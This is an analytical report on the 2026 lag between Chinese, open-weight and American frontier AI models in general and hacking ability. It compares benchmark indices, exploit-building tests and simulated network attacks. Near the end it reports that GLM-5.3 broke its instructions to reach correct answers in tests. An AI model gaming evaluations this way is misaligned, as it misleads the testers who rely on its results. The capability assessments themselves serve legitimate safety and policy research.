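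- How quickly do fixes reach users? Slow installation can turn a repair into a new risk.
- What did attackers do once they could download comparable models? A large rise in successful attacks would count against open release. A small one would be harder to interpret, because the danger might have been exaggerated or the defenders might have used their time well.
- Who had access during the lead? The answer determines which systems had a chance of repair, and whether any attackers had the ability before the public did.

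## How far Chinese and open-weight models trail American ones in general ability

In 2026, estimates of how far the best Chinese and open-weight models trailed the best American ones ranged from about one to eight months, and sometimes differed widely for the same model. These estimates cover general ability, and separate tests are needed to measure the lag in hacking, which Epoch AI put at six to seven months in October. General ability is still a useful starting point because Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning.

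### One scale for many tests

A test, or benchmark, stops being useful once the best models answer nearly everything correctly. Testers then move on to harder questions that older models never attempted. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models that took different tests on one scale, using a method that Ho and colleagues published in 2025.

The method adapts item response theory, which researchers first developed to compare people who sit exams. As the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, each model has one number for its ability and each benchmark has two numbers. The difficulty is the ability that a model needs to score 50%. The slope is how sharply scores rise as ability increases. In simple form:

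expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Nobody knows these numbers in advance. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the recorded scores.

In this invented example, an easy test has a difficulty of 140, a hard test has a difficulty of 155, and both have a slope of 0.1. Model A takes only the easy test and scores 73%, which puts its ability at 150. Model B takes only the hard test and scores 50%, which puts its ability at 155. B is the better model despite its lower score. The difficulties come from models that took both tests. If one such model scored 73% on the easy test and 38% on the hard one, the tests must be about 15 points apart.

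The formula also shows why old tests stop being informative. A model 30 points above the easy test's difficulty would score 95%, and one 35 points above would score only 97%. A simple average of test scores would make those two models look almost equal. The ECI relies more on harder tests to separate them.

Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. The method also assumes that a single number can describe a model, so if a model is excellent at programming and poor at mathematics, its ECI will describe neither skill well.

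### From a score to a lag

A follower's score rarely matches an earlier leader's exactly, so the measured lag depends on which leader the analyst counts from. Epoch AI gave Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from 27 January 2026, a score of 148.2. Among closed models, Grok 4 had scored 147.4 in July 2025 and GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August. Kimi K2.5's lag was therefore 6.6 months counting from Grok 4, or 5.7 months counting from GPT-5.

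Uncertainty in the scores makes a bigger difference. Kimi K2.5 plausibly scored between 145 and 155, and GPT-5 between 146 and 158, so the two models might have been equally good. In its 2026 study of open-weight models, Epoch AI therefore recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. It treated an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. It then measured the lag from the last day on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than the open-weight one.

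This rule can greatly shorten a lag. Suppose it counted Kimi K2.5 as level with GPT-5, and the first clearly better model was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.5 would then have been only 2.3 months behind.

### Epoch AI's results

Epoch AI has published three averages that people often quote side by side.

| Comparison | Period | Average lag | Average gap in points |
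| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese models behind American | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months (lowest 4, highest 14) | not given |
| Open-weight models behind the frontier | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) | 7 (90% interval 0 to 14) |
| Open-weight models behind closed | January to May 2026 | 4 months | 8 (90% interval 7 to 11) |

The longest Chinese lag was 14 months, and it ended in May 2024 when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Epoch AI also found that no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3 by mid-December 2025, eight months after o3 came out.

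The first two rows can both be right, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, partly because not all open-weight models are Chinese. In July 2024 the American company Meta published Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch AI rated level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time. For a few weeks there was no gap between open and closed models, although Chinese models were still behind.

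The studies also measured the lag differently. The Chinese study counted two models as level only if their scores were within one point, while the October 2025 study of open-weight models counted them as level unless the difference was statistically significant. The Chinese study averaged the lag over days, and the October study over levels of ability. So the difference between the estimates of seven months and three and a half does not measure how much better American open-weight models were.

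By late 2026, Chinese models had overtaken American ones as the best open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was about three months further behind the frontier than the strongest Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed, so China's gap with the United States can differ from the gap between open-weight models and the frontier. The open-weight gap is the relevant one for judging what an attacker can download.

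### Points and months

A gap in points does not convert into months at a fixed rate. If the frontier rises by 15 points a year, an 8-point gap equals 6.4 months, but Epoch AI measured an 8-point gap and a lag of four months.

Much of the difference comes from the matching rule. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as level with a closed model that scores somewhat higher, so the four months cover less than 8 points. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. A rise of 8 points in six months is 16 points a year, which is close to the assumed rate.

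The frontier also advances faster at some times than at others. In October 2025 Epoch AI compared its 7-point gap to the distance between o3 and GPT-5, which OpenAI covered in less than four months. In May 2026 it compared the 8-point gap to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months. Companies improve at different speeds too. In July, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot was gaining 13.8 points a year and Anthropic, with Mythos Preview included, 25. At those rates, gaining 8 points would take Moonshot seven months and Anthropic less than four.

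Epoch AI refits the index each time it adds test results, which can change the scores of older models. For example, o3's score rose from about 144 in October 2025 to 147 in May 2026, while GPT-5's stayed at 150. The gap between their scores halved, although neither model had changed.

### Tests that developers cannot see

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, usually finds longer lags than the developers' own results imply. It places models on a scale much like Epoch AI's, but fits the scale to individual tasks and leaves out the slope.

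CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old, while DeepSeek's own results put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old. CAISI's scores imply that GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

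The results for individual tests show where the two accounts part.

| Test (percentage scores from CAISI) | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OTIS-AIME, school competition mathematics | Public | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | Public | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairing software | Public | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | Semi-private | 46 | 63 | 79 |
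| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | Private | 44 | 60 | 78 |

V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by at most 5 points on the public tests and leads it in mathematics. It trails by 16 or 17 points on the two tests that are not public.

One explanation is that developers train their models for tests they can see. They may train them on similar problems, or the answers may get into the training data by accident. Developers also choose which results to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the scores. Epoch AI warns that its own estimates may understate the lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests.

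But the private tests also involve different tasks from the public ones. In PortBench, a model has to rebuild a whole program, while the public mathematics tests have short answers that all the leading models usually get right. V4 Pro might have done badly on PortBench even if the test had been public. Outsiders cannot check this because CAISI has not released the test.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar result for the next leading open-weight model, released on 16 June. It put the model level with GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of about six months. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both less than ten weeks old. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

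Test conditions also affect scores. On each long task, CAISI sets the same limit on how much text every model can read and write. This is fair in one sense, but it penalises a model that would reach the right answer with more work. The prompt can also change the score. GLM-5.2 did 5–10% worse in mathematics until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

Models held to the same limit on text can also differ in cost. V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs. A user with a fixed budget could therefore sometimes give V4 Pro more attempts. CAISI did not measure the lag at equal cost, but it might be shorter than eight months.

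### Five lags for one model

The measured gap between Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, and American models depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The third figure below comes from Raschka and the others from scaling01. Each index from the testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks.

| Measure | Lag of Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
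| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, when the weights came out | 3.1 months |
| ECI, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 months |

The Intelligence Index gives 58% of its weight to short programming problems and agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Kimi K3 is strong at both. The ECI figures are based on a preliminary score that scaling01 calculated from a few tests, so they could change. One of those tests is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

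Trend lines give longer lags than comparisons with the nearest models because they smooth over individual releases. They understate Chinese developers' progress if Kimi K3 was an unusually large step, but comparisons with the nearest models overstate it if Kimi K3 was a lucky result.

Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks gave even more favourable results. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, released a week earlier, on 19 of them. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry. Even if every result is accurate, a company's choice of benchmarks can make the lag look shorter than it would on a broader set of tests.

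The gap differs on other specialised tests. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind in September on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Developers probably have little reason to train for that task.

### Votes instead of tests

Stanford University's AI Index put the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, in which a model with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten votes for every one it loses.

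If the leader's rating is 1,500, a difference of 2.7% is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. The percentage means little because it depends on where the scale starts. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would not change the predicted votes, but it would turn the 2.7% difference into 8%.

The percentage also can't be converted into a time lag without knowing when an American model first reached the Chinese model's rating. Votes measure something different from tests with right answers. Many people ask questions that both models answer well, so their choice may depend on style or length. Kimi K3 ranked above every American model on the part of Arena where visitors judge web pages, in the same week that it trailed on FrontierMath.

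The Stanford figure is good evidence that many users would notice little difference between the best Chinese and American models, but weak evidence of how the models compare on difficult work such as building an exploit, where one may succeed and the other fail.

### Which day the count starts

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most recent case. Raschka found that the first publicly available closed model to match its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index was Claude Fable 5.1. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the count grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

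The lag is shorter if counted from the day customers could first use the model. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Counted from that date, the lag was 52 days. The earlier date is the right one for comparing Chinese and American companies, but attackers could not run the model privately until the weights came out.

Private use before a release also hides part of the American lead. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Raschka leaves out all private models, and Epoch AI leaves out those without enough public test results.

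### Whether the gap is closing

In July, scaling01 drew trend lines that showed Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never catching up on the ECI. Moonshot and Z.ai had the fastest bursts of improvement on the Intelligence Index even after scaling01 corrected for its maximum score of 100, which might make progress near the top look slower. Part of the reason may be that the index tests well-known skills that developers can train for.

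Individual releases show no steady trend either. On Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The last three suggest that the gap is closing, but three is a small sample, and the Llama figure is uncertain. It implies that Llama had matched OpenAI's GPT-4o by July 2024. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up*, which uses a different set of tests for each period, finds that open-weight models matched GPT-4o only in December 2024, with DeepSeek V3. That would make the lag about seven months instead of a little over two.

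Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models rose from three and a half months to four, but four is well within the earlier figure's margin of error, and the method changed between the two studies. CAISI's figures fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2. That fall could also come from timing, since the lag drops whenever a strong new model appears and then grows again. A single release can change the gap substantially. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reported that Artificial Analysis expected the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights to cut the gap between open and closed models on its Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3.

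Chinese developers probably caught up a good deal in 2024, and this is the best-supported change in the lag. They had needed 14 months to pass GPT-4, and every later lag measured here is shorter, whichever tests are used. Since 2024 the lag has moved up and down, and no trend holds across the different measures.

### Looking ahead from Mythos Preview

In April, defenders could not have used any of these figures to work out how long followers would take to reach Mythos Preview. scaling01 tried to forecast this in July. Epoch AI had no score for Mythos Preview, so scaling01 converted a score from a similar index published by Anthropic into an ECI of about 161. The trend for Chinese models would reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. The trend for Moonshot alone would reach it in late December. The backward-looking lag at the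 time was only about five months, so anyone who used it to plan repairs would have expected much less time than scaling01 forecast.

Followers may have caught up sooner than forecast. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on the Progress Index than Claude Fable 5, whose ECI of 160 is close to the estimate for Mythos Preview. If the Progress Index and the ECI are consistent for these models, an open-weight model reached roughly the general ability of Mythos Preview seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. They may not be consistent, since Kimi K3's score on another index, the Intelligence Index, had implied an ECI of about 158, but the first tests put it nearer 156. That difference is about two months of progress at 15 points a year.

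## How far the leading American developers are from one another

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public could keep its abilities scarce only until another company released an equal model. In spring 2026 the nearest rivals were American, so the abilities could stay scarce for no longer than the gap between American developers, which could be much shorter than the lead over China.

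Having several rivals further shortens the time before one of them matches a leading model. Suppose three companies each need six months on average to match it, and each independently has the same constant chance of succeeding on any day. The first will then succeed after two months on average. Real rivals are not independent. If all three are waiting on the same new technique or supply of chips, the first match will usually take longer than two months.

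A developer that matches a rival's model can still prevent attackers from using the ability freely by restricting access. OpenAI put strict guardrails on the public version of GPT-5.5 and kept less restricted versions for vetted defenders. But once two companies have the ability, neither can limit access to it on its own, and attackers will look for whichever company has the weaker controls.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

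When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it estimated that another company would need six to eighteen months to release a model with similar hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 was out by 24 April, 17 days later. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that day that AISI considered GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks.

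AISI also tested both models on The Last Ones, a simulated network in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts.

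Ten attempts per model are too few to show that a model that finished three times is better than one that finished twice. Even if both had a one-in-four chance of finishing each attempt, their totals would differ about four times in five.

AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview and published a second set of results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* GPT-5.5's total is one higher in that set.

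| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Mythos Preview, early version | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | 3 | 6 | 2, later 3 |
| Cooling Tower, a range with industrial equipment | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Even a result of 6 against 3 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time if the models were equal. A real difference is more likely because one model completed the second range, which no other model had done.

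Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains much of the disagreement about how Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 compare. Some early comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's partners received the stronger version in April. Many of the tests were also too easy to tell the two models apart. GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest individual tasks on every attempt, and Mythos Preview solved all six.

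When it included harder tests, Epoch AI estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Most of these tests measure how well a model builds exploits. At the earlier rate of progress, OpenAI would have needed about four more months to match Mythos Preview at that skill.

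Later scores are consistent with this estimate. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch AI's hacking index, GPT-5.5 scored 162 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra scored 171. They warned that some scores came from only a few tests. OpenAI had therefore caught up by October at the latest, about six months after Anthropic's announcement.

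Anthropic led OpenAI by about two and a half weeks in completing one simulated attack on an undefended network, and probably by four to six months in building difficult exploits. The longer lead only just reaches the low end of Anthropic's own estimate.

The order has since changed. In December, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had both beaten AISI's hardest range, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 had not. Mythos 5 dates from June, so this partly compares newer models with an older one.

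### The order in late 2026

Anthropic ranked first on general ability in November, with OpenAI and Google close behind. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave most of that order on 17 November. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) gives the leader's score as 65. The ECI figures come from Epoch AI.

| Developer | Best-scoring model | Intelligence Index, November | ECI |
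| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 174 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | roughly level with Fable 5.2 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 166 in October, for Gemini 4 Argon |

Meta was well behind. Its Muse Wonder scored 44 on the Artificial Analysis index in November, although a larger version, Muse Wonder Full, had led one of the index's nine component tests in October. By Raschka's count, Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind the frontier on 3 December. Artificial Analysis did not name an xAI model among the leaders in its written summaries for October and November. xAI was close in 2025, when its Grok 4 came within three ECI points of GPT-5.

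First place changed hands quickly. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with a score of 58. Two days later, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops an AI index reshaped by hidden tests* (Linford, 2026) reported that Google's new model had taken the lead with 59. Anthropic regained first place with Fable 5.2, released on 9 November.

Measured by release date, these gaps are days or weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 17 November, so OpenAI took at most eight days to roughly match Fable 5.2 on the ECI. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released to the public on 13 October, tied with Claude Fable 5.1, which was released on 1 September, a lag of six weeks. That was the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. Its early September release had scored only 157.

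Converting points into time gives longer gaps. Gemini 4 Argon was three points behind the two leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, which is 2.4 months at the trend rate of 15 points a year. By the same arithmetic, the five points between GPT-6 Astra (169) and Fable 5.2 (174) equal four months, yet OpenAI had a model about level with Fable 5.2 within eight days. A trend line is therefore a poor way to measure gaps between companies that release large improvements a few weeks apart.

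Gaps this short leave a company little room to slow down alone. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reported on 1 December that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next frontier model by six weeks, to January. The delay is several times as long as the eight days between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI and Google keep to their own schedules, Anthropic could lose first place as a result.

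How much a defender spends per task can matter more than which leading developer's model it uses. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is larger than the five points that separated the best models of Anthropic and Google in November. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within three points of Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost.

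### Level on an index, unequal at work

Companies with the same score on an index can differ a good deal on a particular kind of work. Epoch AI tested this with tasks from its own staff's jobs, including designing graphics, building data tools, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart report that in the October round, each model received about the same background information as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each of 11 tasks without human help.

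In that round, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported the same average score, 65%, for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. For the next models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong) reported in November an average of 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two were roughly level at the top of the ECI. Neither of these models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task.

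OpenAI's average had therefore not changed, although its Intelligence Index score had risen by five points. The 17-point difference in this test shows that a single overall score can miss large differences on particular tasks. It does not mean that Fable 5.2 is better at office work in general, because the sample is small and the tasks come from one research group.

Other tests reverse the order. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including cybersecurity, chip design and finance, but called it bad at software engineering. Lee's earlier *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found the same pattern in OpenAI's previous model. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but in software engineering GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable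 5.1 scored 167.

By October, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied on Epoch AI's hacking index, even though Anthropic led on the software scores and had attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill partly to better coding. Rankings of general ability or programming therefore can't replace a direct test of hacking.

### Models that outsiders cannot see

All these comparisons use the dates when outsiders could first test or buy a model. The developer has the model's capabilities earlier, while its own staff are using and checking it. The length of this delay is rarely public, but we know its minimum length in some cases.

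| Model | In use or complete by | Wider access | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February, Anthropic's staff | 7 April, announced for selected defenders | 6 weeks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September, Google's partners | 13 October, public | 13 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September or earlier | none; OpenAI released a successor by 17 November | at least 7 weeks, counted to the successor |

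Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported on 28 September that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A shelved model like this has no release date or public score, so it would not have appeared in the indexes in October, even though OpenAI had considered it nearly ready for customers.

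Outsiders occasionally learn about an unreleased model from its results. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported on 7 November that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a 2008 conjecture in quantum computing by the third day. A stronger model than the public knew about may therefore already have been in use, but the result does not show how it would have scored against OpenAI's or Google's private models.

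Developers can also change a model without renaming it. The two versions of Mythos Preview differed enough to alter AISI's view of the frontier, and AISI noted that large jumps do not always come with a new release. A researcher who dates an ability by the model's name may therefore give the later version's ability the earlier version's date.

These delays make the order among American companies uncertain. When two releases are eight days apart and private use may last six weeks, the company that released second could easily have had the ability first. The delays matter less for a lag of six or seven months, but they still change its length.

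### The effect on estimates of the lead over China

If both countries' private delays were known, the correction would be simple:

lead between abilities = lead between releases + American delay − Chinese delay

Suppose a Chinese company releases a model four months after an American company released an equally capable one. If the American company had used its model privately for six weeks before release and the Chinese company for two, the capability existed in the United States about five months before it existed in China. In general, comparing release dates understates the American lead when American companies use their models privately for longer than Chinese companies do, and overstates it when they do so for less time.

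Developers' own comparisons have the same problem. According to Transformer, DeepSeek said in April that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models. DeepSeek could test only models it had access to, so its estimate could not fully account for unreleased American models.

American developers probably now wait longer than Chinese developers to release their models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back strong models on safety grounds, while Z.ai and Moonshot each published their weights about two weeks after announcing a model. But outsiders mostly don't know how long the Chinese companies had those models before announcing them. A Chinese developer could also keep a strong model private for its own use or for the state. Release dates therefore probably understate the American lead, but outsiders cannot calculate by how much.

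The correction matters most when the adversary is a government that might have access to a company's private models. For a criminal who has to download the model, the relevant date is still the day the weights are released. Defenders outside the company likewise gain nothing from the weeks before they receive access. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview in February, but a partner that received it in April could not begin its own search for flaws until then.

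## How far open-weight models trail in hacking ability

In 2026, testers put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. The estimates vary because testers measured different skills and because each strong new release shortens the lag for a while.

| Tester, date and type of test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
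| AISI, July, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, July, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July, several benchmarks combined | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October, several benchmarks combined | GLM-5.3 | not named | 6 to 7 months |
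| AISI, December, simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | about 4.5 months |

Lyptus Research's estimate of 5.7 months is in the same range.

The time followers took to match Mythos Preview ranges from under four months to almost seven. It has to be counted separately from most of these figures, because the closed models in the July rows are older and weaker than Mythos Preview.

### Short tasks and long attacks

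For its July study, AISI gave each model 70 short tasks that tested particular skills, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, and eight would normally need an expert with more than ten years' experience. A model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

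At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. It still matched them when AISI used a larger set of 96 tasks and allowed twenty times as many tokens.

GLM-5.2 was further behind on The Last Ones, the simulated company network with a 32-step attack. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

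Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose, hypothetically, that one model succeeds at each step 98% of the time and another 95%. They would look almost equal on short tasks, but the first would finish a 32-step attack in 52% of attempts and the second in 19%. Real steps differ in difficulty. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. It also treated the network result as weaker evidence because it had far fewer networks than short tasks.

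The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI independently found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking and GPT-5.2 in general ability, so the model was about two months closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus.

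Extra attempts help a model that succeeds some of the time, but they do little for one that stalls at the same point on every run. V4-Pro did not get as far through the network as Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that was seven months older and was not at the frontier even at release.

### Building exploits

The gap in building exploits was wider in July. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 along with the fix, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each of 16 levels of control it reaches, from triggering the flaw to running any code on the target.

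In CAISI's July report, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on this test, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

Two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a joint test of Moonshot's new model. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The American models took full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

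The American average is well above Mythos Preview's 57%, so the joint test probably compared Kimi K3 with newer models. The test therefore shows how far Kimi K3 trailed the frontier in July, which is further than it trailed Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had restricted in April.

The two institutes did not convert the gap into months. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, one step further than Opus 4.6. That comparison would put Kimi K3 about five months behind, although the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps by then. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and they based its overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone.

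Kimi K3 did better on general tests than on hacking. The Decoder suggests that this could be a side effect of distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company that trained its model on Claude's answers would collect few examples of that skill.

### GLM-5.3

Axios reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks after the joint test and had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities. Z.ai reported that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) described as more than double its predecessor's result. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to develop exploits had more than doubled over its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

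Z.ai's figure is three points below the 57% CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because different testers ran the two models, and Z.ai pooled GLM-5.3's results across three revisions of each task. But the testers probably agreed fairly well on the older GLM-5.2. CAISI scored it at 21% and later at 24%, and Z.ai's claim of a doubling implies a score below 27%. So GLM-5.3 probably came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits for this one program, while remaining far behind Anthropic's newer Fable 5.

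Testers also have to check how a model reached its answers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported on tests by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 carried out some multi-stage attacks, but in separate tests it broke its instructions to get correct answers, so a tester who checked only the answers would have overrated it.

Two American assessments followed in September. CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking. Twelve days later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. The paper concluded that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, because it competes with Z.ai and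 had predicted in April that such models would come.

Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 lower relative to the closed models. On 16 October it reported that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on its hacking index, matching the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If Epoch AI counted back from GLM-5.3's August release, the model would have matched the best closed models of January or February, which would place it below Mythos Preview.

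That is hard to reconcile with AISI and CAISI's earlier findings that the weaker GLM-5.2 matched a model from February. The most likely reason is the choice of tests, since a model can match Opus 4.6 on short tasks but do much worse on exploits. The index also combines many results into one number, so GLM-5.3 could rank below Mythos Preview overall while nearly matching it on ExploitBench.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5

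By December, AISI had built harder simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's newest model with Claude Mythos 5, which represented the leading closed models in June.

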